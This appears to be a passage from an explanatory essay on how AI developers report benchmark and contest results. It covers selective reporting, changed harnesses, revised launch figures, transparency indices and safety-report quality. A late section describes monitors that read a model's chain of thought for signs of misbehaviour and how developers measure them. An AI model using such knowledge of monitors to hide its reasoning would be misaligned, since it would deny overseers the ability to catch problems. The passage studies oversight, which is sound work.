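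Outsiders also learned little about the system from the contest. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, OpenAI didn't reveal which model it had used. Heise online reports that all participants worked on identical hardware from AtCoder, but a model of this kind almost certainly ran in a data centre.

A year later OpenAI entered both divisions, again with advance notice. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* page listed a 600,000 yen bonus for anyone who won and beat the AI, but nobody collected it. Understanding AI reports that the organisers chose an optimisation problem meant to favour people, and that Dębiak thought humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score.

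In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems for 8,300 points, and the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system could not solve two of the problems for more than two hours while people watched. Borys Minaiev, an OpenAI researcher, said during the broadcast that the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, ran in a small harness and had no internet access. He didn't give a figure for the computing power it used.

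The 2026 win is easier to believe because OpenAI had lost under similar rules a year earlier, which showed that the contest could produce a result the sponsor didn't want.

Companies have also claimed places in contests where their systems weren't official competitors. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) finals, enough for first place. GPT-5 solved eleven of them, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. Google's entry also reached gold level, and Breuer (2025) notes that it solved a problem that no university team solved. Each ICPC team has three people sharing one computer, and it isn't obvious what the fair equivalent would be for a group of models in a data centre.

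### What made a contest informative

Declaring an entry in advance did the most to make these results trustworthy, because the developer could no longer choose whether to publish. At the 2025 IMO, by contrast, the problems were new and official marking was available, but the public learned which companies had taken part from the companies' own announcements. Companies that scored badly could have kept quiet, so outsiders can't know how many there were. An organiser could fix this by publishing a list of AI entrants before the contest and all their scores after it.

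Official grading matters most where marking requires judgement. AtCoder's automatic tests leave little room for dispute, but a proof or a legal essay can gain or lose points depending on who reads it. The bar exam essays would have been much better evidence if trained examiners had marked them alongside real candidates' essays without knowing which was which.

Unseen problems are the easiest condition to meet, since most contests need new ones every year anyway. Exams that reuse old questions don't meet it, and neither do developers' own tests of their models on past problems.

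Developers have been least open about computing power, though it is possible to report it. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, says its agent came first against 804 people in an ordinary AtCoder contest at a cost of about $1,300. It had already published a less impressive result from a May 2025 contest, in which its agent finished 21st among more than 1,000 people, according to *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. An employer who knows the cost can judge whether the system would be worth using in place of a programmer. "Very expensive" is too vague for that, since OpenAI's and Google's gold scores could have cost a few thousand dollars or a few million.

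## Benchmark scores that were selective, revised or hard to reproduce

A developer that enters a contest gets one official score. On an ordinary benchmark, it can test many versions of a model and publish the best result, and luck alone will make that result too high.

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would get 70% on an endlessly long test. On a real test of about 500 questions, each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect its best version to score

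70 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 73.1%.

The versions are equally good, so the extra three points are pure luck. The excess grows slowly with the number of versions:

| Versions tested | Expected excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

This assumes that luck affects each version's score independently. If the versions all answer the same questions, they share some of that luck, and the excess is smaller. Real versions also differ in quality, so picking the best is a sensible way to develop a model. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of ten scores about 4.4 points above the average, and half of that lead reflects better quality. The developer can remove the half due to luck by testing the winner again on fresh questions and publishing the second result. A reader can't correct for the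 luck without knowing how many versions there were.

A published score can mislead in several ways. A developer can make up a number, report a real result but leave out worse ones, or fail to disclose a test condition, such as extra computing power or the use of a version that nobody can buy. Measurement noise can also move a score by a few points even when nobody has done anything wrong. The best-known disputes over AI scores involve selection, undisclosed conditions and noise, and none has produced good evidence that a developer made up a number.

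### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a second-place Arena rating of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick. Meta said in the announcement that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". The Maverick that people could download was a different version, which ranked 32nd when the Arena tested it.

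Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but few readers could have guessed how much that mattered. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the version to appeal to human voters. They changed their rules and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. The Arena let developers test unnamed versions and publish only the rating they wanted. To find out how much this could help, the researchers submitted identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, and got different ratings. A developer could gain a few points just by entering the same model twice and keeping the better rating. The difference was larger between two versions of a bigger model, both of which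 had done well in internal tests. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with Meta, but another developer could repeat the experiment.

The Arena's operators replied that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, so a company that submitted fewer hadn't been treated unfairly. That answers a complaint from Meta's rivals, but readers of the leaderboard still need to know how many versions each company tried. A better defence is that the Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which gradually corrects a rating that was initially too high by luck, provided the public model is the same one that was rated.

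If all 27 versions were equally good, luck would add about two standard deviations to the best rating, which is unlikely to explain a fall of thirty places. Customising the model for voters probably mattered much more.

Forlini reports that Meta denied artificially boosting Llama 4's scores with results from an internal version. Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that Meta had "fudged" the results and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, each score may have been genuine, but no single model achieved all of them. His account is well informed, but he hadn't led the work on Llama 4 or run the tests himself, and he had left Meta by the time he spoke.

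### o3 and FrontierMath

Epoch AI wrote FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems, so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training. In December 2024 OpenAI presented its o3 model and said it had scored just over 25% on it. Earlier models had scored below 2%.

Epoch AI revealed only on the day of the presentation that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose the funding before then. A contractor complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing it earlier. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except for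 a held-out set.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Nobody has shown that it broke this promise, but outsiders had no way to check. Even without training on the problems, a developer that has them can test several versions and settings of a model and keep whichever scores best. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of OpenAI, asked the company to say whether it had used the problems "directly or indirectly". Separate scores for the held-out problems and the ones OpenAI had seen would show whether the access had helped o3.

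When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. There are innocent explanations for most of the gap:

- OpenAI had said in December that the 25% came from a setting with heavy computing power. Its chart also showed a lower score, roughly in line with what Epoch AI later found.
- The model on sale wasn't the one from December. OpenAI had tuned it for everyday use, where speed and cost matter.
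- The test had grown. OpenAI's figure came from 180 problems and Epoch AI's from 290.

Computing power and the change of model must account for much of the drop, because the larger test and noise can't explain all of it. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the new set kept all of those problems and o3 failed every added one, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. The standard error of a 10% score on 290 problems is about 1.8 points, so noise is too small to explain the rest.

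The 25% was probably a true score for a system that customers never got. OpenAI had mentioned the computing power, but most people remembered only the score. The concealed funding damaged trust more, because it made readers doubt a result that may have been sound.

### How ARC-AGI-3 measures people

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caused a bigger argument in September 2026, over a test with an unusually detailed human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, describes the test's 135 small puzzle games, which come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few controls, and must work out the rules and the goal. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for its prize competition.

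To get a human baseline, the foundation brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and gave each game to about ten people who had never seen it. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation excluded sessions where people rushed through with little effort, and kept a game only if at least two people completed every level.

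The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore partly reflects how it chose them, and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) were complete solutions. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. The foundation says the private games are harder.

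The score depends on how many actions the player needs. On each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median person as the baseline. With an even number of people, it takes the slower of the middle two. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula:

level score = (baseline actions / AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

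An AI system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25% on that level, and one that doesn't complete the level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first, and a system that completes only the first four can't score above 10/15, or 67%. The final score is the average over all games.

This makes the percentages hard to interpret. A system could score 63% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing 63% of the games perfectly and completing no levels in the rest.

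The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at launch in March 2026, the foundation compared AI systems with the second-best of the ten players. It later switched to the median, an easier baseline, because one lucky early choice could decide who came second. It also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, so that a good level could make up for a slightly poor one. The foundation put the total effect at half a point, but the leading models all scored below 1% at the time. The choice of baseline matters far more for a system close to human performance.

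### Astra's two scores

The foundation tested Astra on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that the developer designed. For Astra, it also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each setting for how much the model reasons:

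| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, score | Provider Adapter, score | Standard harness, cost | Provider Adapter, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

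OpenAI advertised 99.9%, the highest score in the table, and disclosed in its announcement that it reports the maximum score at any effort level. Selecting the maximum made little difference here, because the six Provider Adapter scores average 98.3%, while the harness made a difference of 37 points.

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained what went wrong when the foundation tested an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output.

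OpenAI has the better argument when the comparison is with people. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and it would be unfair to wipe their memory after every move. The settings also exist in OpenAI's ordinary products. Astra's runs with the Provider Adapter cost less at every level of effort, so the higher score didn't come from spending more.

The case for the Standard harness is that it lets people compare companies. A harness can contain much of its designers' ingenuity, as the foundation found when researchers built harnesses for a few of the public games. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the same model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation therefore decided at first not to use such harnesses for its official scores.

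After OpenAI's July post, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet distinguished harnesses built to solve the benchmark from general settings available to all customers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepted the general settings if developers clearly reported them and the cost, but acknowledged a "potential parity issue" when companies use different ones. ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately and labels them.

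Live Science describes the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features available to anyone who builds on OpenAI's models. Both can be right, because Anthropic can't run Claude through OpenAI's system but can offer similar features of its own. TNW also reports that, with a harness from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level.

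### The wrong number for the predecessor

A table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's score of 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the older official set-up. OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran Astra with two changed settings "to better match real-world performance", but doesn't say that Sol's score came without them.

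Many news outlets repeated the comparison, and TNW admits it was one of them. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a roughly eightfold improvement. Nobody has published Sol's semi-private score with the new settings. If those settings raised it by the same factor as they did on the public games, Sol would score about 22%.

This is hard to excuse as an oversight, because in July OpenAI had argued that 7.8% seriously understated what Sol could do and recommended comparing models with the two settings switched on. In September it used the same 7.8% in a comparison that made its new model look better. The comparison was misleading, but every number in the row was genuine, and a careful reader could find the main condition in the footnote.

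The foundation also makes the mistake easy, because ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.95% for the GPT-6 models and 7.78% for the GPT-5.6 models in a single column. Others caught up quickly. By 20 November 2026 the list included GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, so the test can no longer separate the leading companies' models.

### What "beating people on 96% of levels" means

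Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. These figures come from the maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, which scored 98.6%, not from the 99.9% run.

On each level, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed it, which does not mean that it beat 96% of people. In the public game that the foundation calls ft09, for example, ten people tried the game and four finished the last level, so the baseline for that level is the third most efficient of the four. An AI system could beat that baseline while two of the ten people did better. But the baseline is also harder to match than the average tester's performance, because the other six never completed the level. Using the foundation's public records, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48%.

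The human players also had little reason to save actions. They earned $5 for each game they solved in a fixed amount of time, which rewards speed. People paid this way may well click around quickly rather than stop and think, as they would if they were paid to use as few actions as possible. Some did restart levels to find a shorter route, but a bonus for efficiency would have given a better idea of what people can do. The 52% figure therefore probably exaggerates Astra's advantage.

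Counting actions also means that Astra can reason for any length of time between moves without a penalty. If the $17,332 for its run at maximum effort covered all 55 games, each game cost about $315. The foundation paid its testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus bonuses.

Even so, Astra worked out unfamiliar games that nobody had explained and then played them efficiently, which no model could do six months earlier. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. The foundation also said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. The evidence supports the narrow claim of parity on the benchmark well, even though the test favours Astra in some ways.

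### Scores that changed after the launch

OpenAI kept editing Astra's announcement after it went online on 3 September. Forlini compared archived copies and found these changes:

| Score | First copy | About three hours later | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
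| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test, and OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit recent software flaws. OpenAI later restored two more figures to their original values, with Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and Sol at 5.5% on ExploitBench.

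Some edits favoured Astra, which kept its 97.6% on FrontierMath while Fable 5.1's score dropped. Others worked against it. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI raised Fable 5.1 from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. OpenAI had run the Claude models on that test itself, so it was correcting its own results in a rival's favour. It also doubled the ExploitBench score of Sol, its older model, so Astra's 39% was about three times Sol's score instead of seven times.

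OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points, depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected the models people could use. Sol's 11.5%, for example, came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because these details are usually still changing in the last days before a launch.

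Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They described how a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also criticised Astra's system card, which gives almost no detail about the hallucination test and omits the number of questions. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of a change from 4.2% to 2% could be noise.

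The sizes of the changes help distinguish these explanations. The FrontierMath percentages fit a test of 41 problems, where 36 correct answers give 87.8% and 32 give 78%. Fable 5.1's drop of nearly ten points would then be a difference of four problems. For a model that gets about 85% right, the standard error on 41 problems is 5.6 points, so a rerun could easily produce that gap. OpenAI's explanation that the change was noise is quite convincing here, though describing it as a few points was an understatement.

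The hallucination rates for both models fell at the same time and then returned to exactly their old values, 4.2% and 12.2%. Noise is a poor explanation, because a fresh run would be unlikely to reproduce both numbers. OpenAI probably switched between two sets of results, perhaps with different grading or settings, and eventually kept the less flattering set. Its announcement says Astra makes a certain kind of false claim about its abilities three times less often than Sol. Under the temporary figures, that would have been nearly five times.

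The score on ARC-AGI-3 changed as well. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the foundation's result at maximum effort. The published score of 99.9% matches the foundation's result at high effort. OpenAI seems to have replaced one genuine score with a higher one.

The edits look rushed and seem to combine corrections, noise and some selection, but there is no sign that OpenAI invented anything. OpenAI could have avoided most of the suspicion by publishing a dated note of each change and the reason for it, a practice Chen would like to become the norm.

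The announcement also included tests on which Astra scored lower than Fable 5.1. Astra trailed by 61.2 to 65.7 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. But OpenAI left out GDPval, its own test comparing models with professionals. Live Science reports that Astra did significantly worse than Sol on Artificial Analysis' variant of GDPval. TNW suggests a drop of around 80 rating points, which would mean beating Sol about 39% of the time if the points work as they do in chess. The two tests use different graders, but the drop makes selective reporting a more plausible explanation for the missing GDPval score.

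### SWE-bench Verified

Scores can also become incomparable when nobody hides or revises anything. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model solves one by changing the code so that a set of tests passes. For over a year it was the number that companies quoted most often to show that their models could program, but they ran it in different ways:

| Model | How the developer ran the test |
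|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of the 500 problems, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool |
| Claude 4 | All 500 problems, no planning tool, reasoning switched off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently as for Claude 4, average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning switched on, average of 25 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, average of 5 trials |
| OpenAI's models from o3-mini onwards | 477 problems, average of 4 trials where OpenAI gave details |
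| Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 problems, with a command line, a file tool and a submit tool, average of 10 trials |

OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they wouldn't run on its computers. If a model solved 382 of the other 477, OpenAI would report 80.1%, but the model's score on the full set would be between 76.4% and 81.0%, depending on how many of the 23 it could solve. Companies have often announced leads smaller than that 4.6-point range, so the missing problems alone can decide which company is ahead.

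Changing a model's tools or switching on reasoning affects what it can do, so either change can raise or lower the score by an unknown amount. The number of trials matters less when the scores are averaged, because more trials make the average steadier, not higher. If a single run varies by 1 point, the average of 5 runs varies by 0.45 points and the average of 25 by 0.2. Counting only the best trial, or taking a vote among many, can raise the score. On AIME, the mathematics contest, OpenAI scored o1 by a vote among 64 attempts and o3 by a vote among 8. For GPT-5, it apparently dropped voting and gave the model tools. A reader comparing those three scores couldn't tell how much of the progress came from the models.

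Scores from one company's models are also hard to compare when the testing method changes. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 listed its SWE-bench score in a table with those of other models, but only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came from the same method. Each change in method may have been an improvement, and there is a good case for testing every model with the tools it will have in use. Launches are also hurried, and a company may report only five trials because the other five crashed.

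A company can easily deal with this by publishing two scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported 54.6% on the 477 problems and added that the score would be 52.1% if the missing 23 counted as failures. A company that changes its tools or settings could do much the same by also running its previous model under the new method. Anthropic and OpenAI both still have their older models, so the extra run would take some computing time and perhaps a day before launch.

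## What developers' reports disclose and leave out

Researchers have checked many companies' documents against a fixed list of questions to find out what developers usually publish, which a few disputed launches can't show.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest of these reviews is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build into many products. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how customers use their models.

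Seven of the companies filled in their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 89.4% of the items. The companies could then clarify or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. On testing, the results were as follows:

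| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside parties hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |

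Almost every company publishes scores that show what its model can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released what an outsider would need to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues point out that capability scores help sell a model, whereas risk results could invite lawsuits. Google published some risk results for Gemini 2.5 Pro but isn't among the four companies credited with doing so, probably because the index counts only results that appear at the same time as the model.

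None of the index's 100 indicators covers whether a company compared its model with people, so a company could get full marks without running a human baseline. The index also measures disclosure rather than the quality of the tests. This creates a risk that *Evaluation Cards* calls "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a complete report as proof of a good test, although the report shows only that the test is well documented.

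### How much transparency fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but the 2025 score is hard to compare with the earlier ones because the researchers had rewritten the list of indicators. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, nine were unchanged, and several of the others were stricter. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which still treated the 2025 edition as the current one in October 2026, advises caution about the drop for this reason.

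The number of companies that filled in reports also fell, from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. The 2024 reports often revealed things the companies had never published before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part in 2025, and one company told the researchers that its team was too busy.

The new mix of companies can't explain the whole drop. Without xAI and Midjourney, the two lowest scorers, the 2025 average would still be only about 45.5. The clearest sign of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it didn't in 2025. I think transparency probably fell, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

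Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in 2025 after an improvement the year before. It adds that developers of leading models rarely report results on "responsible AI" benchmarks, which cover qualities such as fairness and privacy.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Disclosure theory would predict this if few customers notice what is missing. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which probably ask more questions before buying than people choosing a chatbot do.

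### What developers report about social harms

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, counted developers' own tests more directly. They examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They recorded what each covered in seven areas, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of the people who label data.

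Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. The comparison of rigour is a little unfair to developers, because Reuel and colleagues generally included outsiders' papers only if they had passed peer review, but didn't require this of developers' release reports.

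In the study's interviews, staff at developers said that the disclosures it covers get low priority unless they help customers adopt the product or a rule requires them. The study doesn't cover comparisons with professionals, but by the same reasoning, developers would have a reason to publish a comparison that helps sell the product, and usually wouldn't have one to publish a comparison in which the product does worse.

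### Three reports on chemical and biological risk

Developers use reports on dangerous capabilities to argue that a model is safe to release. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time. Two of the researchers independently scored most of the tests, all three settled disagreements together, and the companies could object before the scores became final. McCaslin had also led the work on STREAM. The checklist came out after the three reports, so the developers hadn't seen it when they wrote them.

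| | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Criteria at least partly met, per test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, so each developer could improve its report by copying the others. No report met any of the remaining seven. None included an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a statement of what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

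Google DeepMind's report gave no human score and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with the company's earlier models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On the virology test, though, the experts had answered a harder version than Gemini did, which made Gemini look better.

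OpenAI's report shows how a test's format can hide progress. In the virology test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later gave both models its recommended version, which requires picking every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to detect the improvement. OpenAI named the format it used but did not explain how it could affect the scores.

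### Do the results support the safety claims?

In a widely read post, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argues that developers report results that often look alarming, then declare the model safe enough without explaining how the results support that conclusion.

OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. It said o3 had nearly reached the top of the scale on the first, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with biological threats, but hadn't reached that point. It may have been right, because making a weapon takes practical skills that a written test can't measure, but readers couldn't tell what score would have led OpenAI to a different conclusion.

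Anthropic's reports contained thresholds, but Stein-Perlman objects that the company mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones its decision depended on. After testing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said one set of biology questions had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it said the models scored below the threshold on those questions but didn't mention the earlier warning.

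A human baseline is therefore only part of a safety argument. Suppose experts score 40% on a test and a model scores 55%. A developer could argue that the model is dangerous because it knows more than experts do, or that it is harmless because experts rely on hands-on skill that the test leaves out. Unless the developer chooses between these interpretations before it sees the score, it can use the same result to support either one.

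One reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended very high thresholds, arguing that a model can do well on current tests and still be of little practical use, because the tests don't require it to remember things over a long period or keep learning. That may justify the developers' conclusions, but it doesn't excuse leaving this reasoning out of their reports. A company that believes beating experts on a written test isn't dangerous can say so and name a test on which it would be.

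### Under-elicitation

Stein-Perlman's second complaint is that developers make too little effort to bring out what their models can do. A developer may have a reason to prefer a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, but haste and poor software can produce one too. He gives three examples:

- **RE-Bench.** On part of this test of AI research skills, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6.
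- **Meta's hacking tests.** Other researchers repeated some of Meta's tests with better methods, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.
- **Google DeepMind's research test.** The company first reported a score of about 0.15, based on one attempt. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and it rose to about 0.72.

In the first example, the gap between the two testers' scores was ten times as large as the improvement from one model to the next. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain the difference, though there may be a good reason for it. In the second, Meta correctly concluded that its model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, as Stein-Perlman accepts, but its tests couldn't have shown that.

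Allowing several attempts makes sense in a safety test, but not in a comparison with a person who had only one. Anthropic once planned to give models ten attempts at each task, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily.

Stein-Perlman says he picked the worst examples he could find, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. His examples show that under-elicitation can be severe, but not how common it is. He also doubts that better tests would do much to change what companies decide to release.

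### System cards in 2026

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) checks the most recent system cards and published research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI against five indicators. It covers only the monitoring of a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. A monitor (a person or another AI system) can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers can measure the monitor's "uplift", which is how many more problems it catches when it sees the reasoning as well as the model's actions. They can also measure whether the reasoning is legible and whether it is faithful to what led to the answer.

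OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first to report uplift as part of an ordinary model release. Google DeepMind has since published detailed results on uplift, legibility and the monitor's performance for Gemini 4 Argon. In this area at least, the company discloses far more than one would have expected from its brief report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic reports uplift, legibility and faithfulness as well, but defines and measures them differently. A higher uplift score for Claude than for GPT might therefore mean that Claude is easier to monitor, or only that Anthropic calculates uplift in another way. Human baselines drawn from different groups have the same problem.

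These measures show that a new kind of disclosure can spread among the leading developers within months. But they concern the oversight of models, so they aren't evidence that developers have become better at comparing models with people.

### Good reasons to withhold

Some secrecy is justified. Developers have good reason to keep test questions private when the questions contain hazardous content or when publishing them could contaminate future tests. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do the same.

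Developers could still publish a single example question, as Reed and colleagues suggest, with the dangerous details removed if necessary. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 describes a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers can't tell whether these ask for simple facts or for a workable plan. One example would make this much clearer and leave the other 32 questions secret. Choosing the example at random would be better still, because the developer couldn't pick an unusually hard one.

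Security is often a weaker reason for withholding information than it sounds. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index describe how they protect their models from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they withhold other information. Wan and colleagues think companies can give this level of detail with little or no loss of security.

Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason not to disclose their training data, which may help explain why none of the 13 says how much of that data overlaps with the test questions. But a company could state, for example, that 4% of the questions appeared in its training data without listing the books and websites it used. OpenAI reported similar figures when it checked GPT-4's exam questions for contamination.

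None of these reasons applies to most facts about a human baseline. Publishing the number of experts, their qualifications, their time limit and their average score doesn't help anyone make a weapon, and it can't contaminate a future model. The human scores missing from the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro were already in published papers.

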